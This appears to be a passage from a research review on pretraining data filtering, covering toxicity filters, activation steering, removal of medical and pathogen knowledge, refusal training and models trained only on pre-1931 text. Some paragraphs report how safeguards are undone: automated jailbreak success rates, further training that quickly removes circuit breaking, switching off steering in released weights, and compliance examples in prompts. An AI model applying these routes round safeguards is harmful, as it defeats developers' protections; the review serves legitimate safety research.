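Recognition suffered much less than next-word prediction. Welbl and colleagues fitted a toxicity probe to each model, and its F1 score was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the strictly filtered one. A model can thus be very poor at predicting the next word of an insult and still represent the insult differently from ordinary prose. Judging by the loss alone would greatly overestimate the damage to recognition.

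Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text by and about minority groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well (with losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted badly, than for tweets in White-aligned English. These results are what one would expect if the classifier makes more mistakes on some groups' text than on others', as the audits suggest.

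### Cleaning the output instead

A developer can also leave the training text alone and intervene while the model writes, which researchers call decoding-time detoxification. In one version, Welbl and colleagues had a model trained on unfiltered text write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. The chance that a harmless prompt would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 44% to 5%. The strictest training filter alone reduced it to 17%. For a company that controls its own servers, filtering the output looks like the better option, since the model keeps whatever it learned.

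Its effect on minority groups is harder to see. The loss rose by at most 0.13 for each group in the test, but the measure can miss serious harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token of an n-token document by more than

−(1/n) · ln ε

If a badly biased filter lets through only one in a hundred million texts about actresses, a model trained on what remains will almost never write about them. Yet its average loss per token on a 100-token text about actresses rises by no more than 18.4/100, or about 0.18. So a small gap in loss between groups isn't good evidence of fairness, even though a large gap is good evidence of bias.

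Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found clearer damage. They tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 after pretraining. One was further training on non-toxic comments. The other three worked while the model generated text: adjusting its internal activity with a toxicity classifier (PPLM), combining its predictions with those of a second model (GeDi), and choosing the least toxic of ten continuations. Xu's team filtered no pretraining data, although a survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), cites their paper and Welbl's together as evidence about detoxifying the training dataset.

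They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on messages in African American English as on the same messages in White-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting, the ratio reached almost 400. Crowdworkers also found that every treated model was more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

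Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. People who label comments as toxic often misread the dialect as rude, and much real abuse mentions minority groups. A classifier trained on these labels therefore treats both the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. All four treatments depend on these labels. Some of the rise in perplexity comes from a mismatch between the training comments and the test tweets, but this probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the dialects.

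The same faulty classifier can therefore do harm whether it filters the pretraining text or the model's output. A developer can quickly replace an output filter, but a gap in the pretraining text affects the model until someone retrains it.

### A theory of why rare concepts blur

Li and colleagues go further than Longpre's team by asking what toxic text does inside the network. A network represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in a space of many dimensions, and the position of its internal activity along that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

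Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

where each v is a direction of length 1, so that the product is the cosine of the angle between the two. Three features spread evenly over a flat plane all have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them sit only 20 degrees apart and the third is as far as possible from both, the crowded pair have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17. A network can give one feature a clear direction by squeezing others together.

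They tested what happens to a rare feature in a tiny network with four dimensions. Its training data came from three generators, each of which produced its own four repeating sequences from a shared set of four symbols. This made 12 features in four dimensions. With N features and M dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) · M))

or more, which here is √(8/44), or 0.43. The team then cut the share of data from one generator and trained the network ten times at each level. Features from the well-supplied generators had an average entanglement of around 0.8. Those from the starved generator were more entangled at first, and came down towards that level as their share of the data grew.

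This shows that scarcity in the training data can make a feature less distinct when a model has very few dimensions for its features. A real language model has far more dimensions and far more features, and nobody can count the features, so we can't use the toy model to work out how rare toxic text must be before the same thing happens.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training each version twice. Even the 0% version's training data contained some toxic text. Welbl and colleagues quote a figure of about 0.6% for the share of C4 documents that score 0.5 or more for toxicity, which is roughly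 120 million tokens in 20 billion.

When the team prompted the base models with four examples and asked them to say whether ToxiGen statements were toxic, accuracy rose with the share of 4chan in the training data. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, hardly changed. Models trained on equal amounts of text scored between 31.2% and 32.8%, with a dip when 4chan made up 25% of the data. Guessing gives a score of 25%, so their scores had little room to fall.

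They also fitted a probe to each of the 384 attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, using 8,960 statements from ToxiGen. Probes in the model trained with 25% 4chan were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate than those in the C4-only model (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), a modest gain for such a large increase in toxic text. The more useful change was that more heads separated toxic from harmless statements particularly well.

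Finally, the team listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about six toxic ones for the C4-only model and about eleven for the other. Both lists also contain names of groups ("gay" in the first, "Jew" and "Jews" in the second). The direction may therefore partly track which groups get attacked, the same fault that Xu's team found in toxicity classifiers.

The models trained on more 4chan data were also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion, and much of the extra text was informal conversation. Training another model with the same amount of polite forum chat in place of the 4chan data would have shown how much of the improvement came from toxicity.

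### Steering a model away from toxicity

If a model has a clear direction for toxicity, a developer can shift its activations the opposite way while it writes. Developers first used this method, called inference-time intervention or activation steering, to make models more truthful. It changes the activations of selected attention heads at every token and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

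Suppose a head outputs two numbers, (2, 1), and the probe has found that toxicity lies along (1, 0). The toxicity reading is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Steering subtracts two units along that direction, which leaves (0, 1) and a toxicity reading of 0. If the head also encodes anatomy along (0.6, 0.8), steering accidentally lowers the anatomy reading from 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 to 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. This loss of 1.2 equals the two units subtracted times the overlap (dot product) between the two directions, which is 0.6. If the overlap had been 0.1, the loss would have been 0.2.

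Li and colleagues steered the 30 heads whose probes were most accurate, testing three steering strengths. They used Perspective API to rate the toxicity of continuations from 0 to 100. The prompts came from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text openings. The researchers also recorded the loss on ordinary web text to measure side effects.

| Steering | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: web prompts | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: web prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
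|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the C4-only model without steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. Toxicity under steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above that share it rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered C4-only model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own best share by experiment.

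It is fairest to compare settings with similar loss, since a developer can always steer harder and accept worse prose. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model has a large advantage. With weak steering it scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the C4-only model reached only 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On web prompts, that advantage nearly disappears at medium strength, where the 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the C4-only model scored 13.3 at 2.88. The paper's claim that the weakly steered 4chan model beat every alternative is therefore true only for ToxiGen.

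Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the C4-only model, which also fits the proposed mechanism badly. If toxic text makes the toxicity direction less entangled, steering should do less accidental damage in the 4chan model. Perhaps that model's toxicity direction is more effective for steering, whether or not it overlaps less with other directions. The team measured entanglement only in the tiny network, so the proposed mechanism remains a conjecture for Olmo-1B.

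The post-training results matter more for ordinary assistants. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the C4-only model scored 29.7 for toxicity on web prompts and the model with 10% 4chan scored 13.0, with almost the same loss. Training on sample answers alone produced a much smaller difference, 28.0 against 25.8. Under an automated attack that searches for prompts to defeat a model's defences, the strongly steered model trained without 4chan gave harmful answers to 46% of 200 prompts, and the one trained with it did so for 38.5%. That gap could easily be due to chance.

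A developer who publishes a model's parameters has a further reason for caution, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off the steering and use the more toxic version.

### How far the results reach

All the models that Longpre's, Welbl's and Li's teams trained are small by current standards, and greater size could help or hurt. A larger model has more dimensions to keep concepts apart, but it also learns more concepts. The effect of the pretraining text's age, at least, was clearer in Longpre and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models than in their 20-million-parameter ones, so the influence of pretraining text doesn't necessarily fade as models grow.

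Two papers from 2026 study larger models, but each addresses only part of the question. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans the training text itself and uses models of up to seven billion parameters. It measures the toxicity of their output and their MMLU scores, but not their ability to recognise toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) trained a finished three-billion-parameter assistant to produce less toxic text, and the assistant also became more accurate at spotting implicit hate in tweets. Longpre's team found that pretraining filters reduced toxic output but made recognition worse, and this result suggests that the same trade-off need not hold for post-training. But the assistant had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show that post-training can make up for toxic text missing from the pretraining data.

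*GAPS* (2026) reports that methods that steer a model only when the text in front of it is toxic gave lower perplexity than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. Part of the damage in Li's experiment may therefore come from constant steering, and a developer might reduce that damage without adding 4chan data. But these methods still need the model, or something attached to it, to recognise toxic text.

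Another weakness is that Longpre's and Li's teams both used Perspective API to rate the models' output, and Longpre's team also filtered with it. Welbl and colleagues compared its ratings with those of human raters. The humans agreed that detoxified models were less toxic, but most of the texts that Perspective API still rated as very toxic after strong detoxification were false alarms. Of the flagged texts from their most strictly filtered model, 30% contained the word "gay", compared with 4% for the unfiltered model. A very low toxicity score may therefore partly reflect a model's avoidance of mentioning certain groups. Li's team measured the side effects of steering on general web text, where such avoidance would hardly show.

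Toxicity also differs from contrarian opinion. Perspective API defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. A courteous essay defending the miasma theory would probably score close to zero, while an insult to its author would score high. A model can often detect abuse from tone and vocabulary, but it has to follow a polite essay's claims to recognise the miasma theory in it. The finding that models still recognise most toxic text after heavy filtering may therefore overstate how well they would recognise unfamiliar ideas.

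Toxic text and contrarian views overlap in places. Welbl and colleagues' raters found it unclear whether discriminatory political opinions or rudeness towards Nazis counted as toxic. The 4chan posts used to train Olmo-1B came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, so they probably contained many contrarian claims as well as abuse. Li's team tested whether the model had become better at spotting toxicity, but not whether it had become better at understanding those claims or arguing for them.

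## Does removing a field of knowledge leave a model helpless when the subject comes up?

Toxic text appears in small amounts across the web, and filtering it out leaves most subjects in place. Developers can also try to remove a whole subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the biology of dangerous pathogens and Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Both teams largely succeeded in keeping their models ignorant of the subject, so their experiments show what a model does when a user raises a subject that was left out of its training text.

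### How the two teams removed a subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from general web pages. The last 50 billion contained far more scientific papers and practice questions, as is common at the end of pretraining. To build their blocklist, the team used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted biology, and kept 6,178 of the terms. The strong filter dropped every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the last. A weaker filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stage and dropped only 4.96% of that stage's documents.

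Both versions of the filter removed harmless documents. On a test set full of near misses, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a market report on oil prices that mentioned a Covid variant and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

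Rathi and Radford chose to remove medical knowledge because small models know too little about dangerous subjects for its removal to be noticeable. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and infectious disease as medicine, but not psychology, public health or childcare. They hoped to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine.

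For one series of models, the team removed whole medical documents from the training data. For the other two, they filtered individual tokens, either masking them (leaving them in the context without training on them) or removing them (blanking them out). To find the medical tokens, they picked out about 600 features inside an existing model that respond to medical text, used these to label a sample of documents, and trained a small classifier on the labels.

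About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document filter classed 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those were medical. Filtering by document therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical sentences in documents about other subjects.

### What the models no longer knew

The table compares the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* with two filtered ones. The biology questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge about pathogens and laboratory methods, used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology rows. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene.

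| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, choosing among four options | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when it rated each answer separately. When it could see all four options, it scored 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. The options probably still gave hints, so the second row, which shows the separate ratings, is the better guide to what the model knew. The unfiltered model was not an expert either, and scored only 11 points above guessing on that version of the test.

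To check whether the filtered models had had less practice with multiple-choice questions, the team trained the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 such questions, after filtering them with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the four-option biology test, so the gap remained. The same training raised the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score by almost ten points, which suggests that the weaker filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA has little to do with biology.

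Rathi and Radford express the loss of medical ability as a slowdown in computation:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times and token removal a slowdown of over 7,000 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The team gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and the slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. On medical articles, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering performs about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the one trained with token removal about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million. The smallest model the team trained had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000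 seems to come from extending the trend beyond the trained models, which makes the exact number less trustworthy than the gap between the two methods.

On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions, but less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. Neither method noticeably lowered scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Very aggressive filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, made the models worse at everything.

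The models' written answers are more revealing than the scores. The team gave the models common health questions from web searches, and another language model judged the answers. Token filtering cut the correctness of the answers by a factor of ten according to the main text, or up to twenty according to a caption. Asked how adults get botulism, one filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three kinds of filtered model treated "cold" as a low temperature, and one wrote that Covid occurs below 70°F.

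None of these models indicated that it didn't know. Each related the unfamiliar subject to a more familiar one and wrote a fairly fluent wrong answer, much as critics of filtering predict. The document-filtered model did better. For example, it suggested blood thinners for a blocked artery, but it also mentioned "lung marrow", which doesn't exist.

### Losing a field and losing a fact

Filtering out a field removes its facts and also most of the material from which a model could work them out. Removing only the facts has much less effect. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this with Persian text and models that already had the facts in English. Even after the removal of every Persian sentence that named both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, the model still got many of those facts right in Persian. According to the paper,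 it pieced them together from neighbouring sentences. A broader cut, which removed 8.5% of the Persian tokens, lowered the scores further. Removing a similar amount of text at random did not have the same effect.

In *Under the Influence* (2026), removing the text that supported a set of facts lowered accuracy on those facts by 3.7 points for a model trained on web text and 3.2 points for one trained on Wikipedia. These small drops are weaker evidence than they look because the models had learned few of the facts to begin with; the Wikipedia model got 13.4% right on the full test.

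A similar leak appears in research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget. Researchers often use a model that never saw the unwanted examples as their standard of perfect forgetting. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested such a model on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The model correctly answered a considerable share of the questions left out of its training, perhaps because they resembled examples it had seen. Even so, guessing an invented author's profession from patterns among the other authors is different from having learned a fact about that author.

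Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. When they waited until 40% of the way through training to start filtering, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

These results are awkward for a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject, but they should reassure anyone worried about losing knowledge by accident, because a model can fill many small gaps from the remaining pages. The botulism answers came after a deliberate attempt to remove every trace of medicine from the training data.

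### Reading about a subject the model never studied

A model that lacks facts can still be useful if it can reason from supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The papers came from the corpus the team had used to define the unwanted subject. The team tested each model both closed-book and open-book.

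When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model. The filtered models could use knowledge in the prompt that had been removed from their training data. This is the clearest evidence in either experiment against the strongest version of the worry, that a model cannot handle anything missing from its training data.

The same test also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever the text concerns a forbidden subject. Models trained this way answered badly even when the prompt contained the answer. They handled a passage about the subject worse than filtered models, which had never learned the subject at all. So if an assistant can't follow an article on some topic, that topic may still have been in its pretraining data.

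The team meant the questions to be easy with the abstract at hand. Some may be harder, because the instructions to Claude also asked for "deep understanding" and solid background knowledge, but each answer had to be in the paper. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model could apply an unfamiliar theory to a new case, such as the town with the marsh and the fouled well.

The filtered models had other advantages. They were trained on ordinary biology and a great deal of other science, so they had learned what viruses and proteins are before they were given the abstracts. The abstracts also described accepted research, and nothing in the training data gave grounds for doubting it.

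Rathi and Radford did not run an open-book test, but when a question contained medical words, their filtered models repeated the words and almost always misused them. This suggests that a passage may be of little help to a model whose training data rarely included the words in it. Their models were smaller, though, and their filter was much more thorough.

### Recognising the subject and declining to discuss it

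A model trained on data with medical text filtered out can be close to useless on medicine and still represent medical text differently from other text. Rathi and Radford fitted a probe to each of their filtered and unfiltered models to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

The team also tried refusal training on medicine. Their 1.8-billion-parameter assistants learned from examples to decline health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests as usual. The team then tested them on new questions of both kinds, and repeated the training three times with different random starting points.

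After token removal, the model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. After token masking, it refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

At least for a field of knowledge, complete ignorance made refusal easier to learn, which contradicts the intuition that a model must learn dangerous material before it can learn to refuse it. The outcome depended on the filtering method, though, and partial ignorance seems to have been worse than either complete ignorance or full knowledge. One possible reason is that the document-filtered model had seen medical words on many other pages without learning the subject properly, so it couldn't clearly recognize health questions as either unfamiliar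 or medical. Rathi and Radford didn't test that explanation.

How poorly the document-filtered model did also depended on the form of the refusal. In a second version, the model only had to produce a special refusal marker instead of a sentence. The model trained with token removal again did best, but the document-filtered model was only slightly behind and refused far fewer ordinary requests than before. A developer who filters by document might avoid much of the problem by changing how the model learns to refuse.

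The token-filtered models had more trouble with distinctions within the missing subject. The team fitted probes to their smallest models (61 million parameters) to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The token-filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered model and also worse than the document-filtered one, although all of them could separate either specialty from non-medical text. Token-filtered models seem to represent much of medicine as a single unfamiliar subject. Larger models might do better, since size narrowed the gap on the simpler task, but the team didn't report this test for them.

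A model with no medical knowledge can learn to decline all medical questions, but it would probably struggle with a finer rule, such as answering questions about migraine but declining those about dangerous viruses. A moderator or a librarian needs that kind of distinction more often than a blanket refusal.

### How hard is the gap to fill later?

Removing a subject would hardly matter if anyone who needed it could restore it with a little extra training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over 10,000 steps. The subject remained hard to restore throughout, whereas a few hundred steps had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary further training on encyclopedia articles did not restore the subject in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards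 added after pretraining.

The extra text was less than a thousandth of the models' pretraining data, and the team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Still, the result supports the view that a gap left by pretraining is hard to close with little additional training. That difficulty is the purpose of the method for a developer worried about weapons, but it is a nuisance for a hospital that downloads a model and finds that it lacks knowledge of some harmless topic.

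Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as the RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. They also point out that a developer can restore a subject more easily than an outsider can. Most of a filter's effect comes early in training, so a developer can add the missing text back at a later stage with much less compute than starting again would take.

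Other methods can make the missing knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model during pretraining to become worse at predicting it. To reach the unfiltered model's loss, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined biology knowledge during training to a set of parameters that the developer can then delete. The resulting model, with 254 million parameters, was harder to retrain than a strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps.

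O'Brien's team tried, without success, to deepen the models' ignorance by adding false information, which they expected to work better than only leaving the subject out. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The false papers made the models slightly slower to learn the real subject afterwards, but on most tests they raised the filtered models' scores about half the time. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the questions. They also think that the papers, falsified one by one, did not form a coherent set of wrong beliefs. But propaganda usually repeats the same claims, so this result is weak evidence about models trained on a consistent falsehood.

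### Why do the toxicity experiments point the other way?

Longpre et al. and Li et al. found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. In the experiments on medicine and biology, however, models trained on filtered data could still recognise the subject, and could even learn to decline requests about it more reliably.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning knowledge, which is concentrated in a few documents, but not propensities, which it can pick up from all sorts of text.

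O'Brien and colleagues tested this hypothesis on two assistants of 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues, one of which had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered assistant was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and prompts containing examples of compliance were substantially more effective on it. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the comparison with the biology models is loose because the experiments differ in model size, filter, amount of post-training, and whether the target was knowledge or a propensity. O'Brien and colleagues caution against extending the result to large models.

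*Bergson* (2026) gives some support to the claim that knowledge is concentrated. It took a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, trained it further on text that was mostly about the removed biology, and estimated how much each token helped it on the biology test. Training again without the most helpful 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, while leaving out a random 10% raised it by 0.003, so a small part of the text clearly provided much of the benefit. But *Bergson* didn't run this comparison for a propensity such as politeness or compliance, so it doesn't show that propensities are any more widely spread.

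Rathi and Radford look instead at what the model has to detect. A model without medical training can decline a medical question simply because it never learned to predict the question's tokens. A model whose training data was filtered for toxicity has still seen nearly all the words that make up an insult, but only in harmless sentences. It has to judge whether the words are toxic in combination, which is much harder than separating learned tokens from unlearned ones.

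This explanation accounts for why refusals were best after removal, which hid the medical tokens completely, and worse after masking, which left them visible in the context. It also accounts for the trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both consist of unlearned tokens and unfamiliarity doesn't distinguish them. However, the evidence comes from one team studying one subject, and Rathi and Radford offer the mechanism as a likely explanation of their results without having measured it directly.

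Both explanations can be true, because the first is about which behaviours a filter can prevent and the second is about which categories a filtered model can still recognise.

### What would this mean for contrarian views?

Neither team removed an opinion, so applying their findings to contrarian views requires a large inference. It is larger still because both subjects were stand-ins chosen for being easy to define and test, the largest models had 6.9 billion parameters, and much of the evidence consists of multiple-choice scores. The trend that Rathi and Radford found might even reverse in far larger models, which could learn a subject from the few passages that slip past a filter, and both researchers call for experiments beyond seven billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether the findings carry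 over even to models trained on protein sequences.

A contrarian view is also harder to define clearly than a field like medicine. *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could use safety methods, notes that keyword filters can easily remove specific facts or events, but removing a viewpoint requires a model that can judge what a text argues. HarmFormer's scores on ideological harm suggest that such a filter would make many mistakes.

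Suppose a developer did manage to remove the miasma theory from the training data. Under the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues, the model would lose the theory's particular facts, such as Farr's figures on cholera, and would not easily recover them. But the skill of arguing a side is closer to a propensity, and a filter on miasma would not remove it because the model would have learned it from lawyers, politicians and reviewers. Asked to defend the theory, the model would probably try, and produce a confident essay with thin or invented evidence. The essay might read like the botulism answers. Adding a few genuine pamphlets to the prompt should improve it a good deal.

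If Maini's filtered assistant was easier to lead by example because it had seen less harmful text, developers who hide bad arguments from a model to protect it might instead make it easier to persuade with them, because it has never seen them answered. This is a guess by analogy from one pair of small models.

If Rathi and Radford's explanation is right, the outcome depends on vocabulary. Writers on miasma used words such as "effluvia" that are rare elsewhere, so a filtered model might at least detect that the text is unusual. It might still confuse the theory with the doctrine of the four humours, just as the small models confused two branches of medicine. Many other contrarian views are expressed in everyday words. The argument that it is wrong to have children uses words such as "parents", "harm" and "consent", which would be common in a filtered model's training data. Nothing would mark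 the text as unfamiliar, and the model might mistake it for a more common view, such as concern about overpopulation. The toxicity experiments are probably a better guide to such views, and they found a modest loss of recognition that was largest on the hardest examples.

Researchers could test this by removing pages written by supporters of two views, one with its own vocabulary and one without, while keeping the pages written by critics. If Rathi and Radford are right, the filtered model should still detect the first view but often misread the second.

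The open-book result is the most hopeful one for contrarian views, but also the hardest to extend to them. The biology abstracts filled a gap in the models' knowledge and didn't contradict anything they had learned. A pamphlet on miasma would be harder to use, because the model would have to reason from claims that its training text contradicts.

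## How well does a model trained on a narrow library handle what lies outside it?

The miasma theory would be familiar to a model trained only on Victorian books, but antibiotics, vitamins and electronic computers would not. Several teams have built such models, mostly for historians. A corpus that ends at a given year leaves out far more than the filters in *Deep Ignorance* did, because it excludes every subject, style and opinion that arose later. Other developers train only on works that are free to reuse, or only on the small part of the web that passes a quality filter.

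### A model whose reading stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. At its release, it was the largest such model they knew of.

To see how foreign the later world was to it, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature and measured how improbable each one was according to talkie. The measure, called surprise, is the loss in another unit:

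bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / number of bytes in the text

A byte is about one letter of English, so if one 100-letter description scores 0.2 bits per byte higher than another, talkie gave it a probability about a million times lower (2²⁰). Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around the cutoff for the historical models but stayed nearly flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, so the rise comes from the narrow training, not from later events being harder to describe. But a score can be high either because nobody in 1930 would have expected the event or because its description contains new words and names. It shows that the text is out-of-distribution,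 not how well talkie could reason about it.

talkie's answers to questions give a better idea of its outlook. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answers that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It then warns of old hatreds in Europe and names China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible sources of conflict. Asked about 2026, it predicts steamships that link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already made the crossing in about five, so this forecast would have been out of date when the training text ended. The corpus covers many decades, and a model trained on all of them has no particular reason to answer from the last one.

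### A twin trained on the web

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie on web text instead of old text, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average on standard tests, but the gap roughly halved when they removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

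Some of the remaining gap probably comes from poor transcription. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page in the corpus is a scan that a program has turned into text, often badly. In a controlled comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The twin's training text was clean as well as modern, so comparing the two models slightly understates how well a model can learn from old books.

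Luo's team tried to separate unfamiliar subjects from unfamiliar style using HellaSwag, the test on continuing everyday scenes. They kept only the questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of these in old-fashioned prose. Baking cookies, for example, might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing scores 25%. TypewriterLM is the team's own model, with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913.

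| Model | Original | Timeless subjects | Old-fashioned prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |

Changing the subjects made almost no difference, but rewriting the prose lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 12 points, even though the scenes were still about everyday life. If the rewriting had simply made the questions harder, the historical models would have lost points too, but two of them gained and talkie's score held steady. A model can therefore do badly on an old pamphlet because of how it is written, even when the model can understand the content. Qwen3-4B still answered more questions correctly in the unfamiliar style than any of the historical models did in their own, because its broad training on far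 more text more than made up for the mismatch.

talkie also has gaps inside its own period. Luo and colleagues asked it about 719 events from before 1931, using only events that a modern model could explain and date. The base model gave the right year and some correct detail for 2.9% of them, and the chat version for 34.5%. Most of that difference must come from post-training drawing out what the base model had already learned, so testing a base model alone can badly understate its knowledge.

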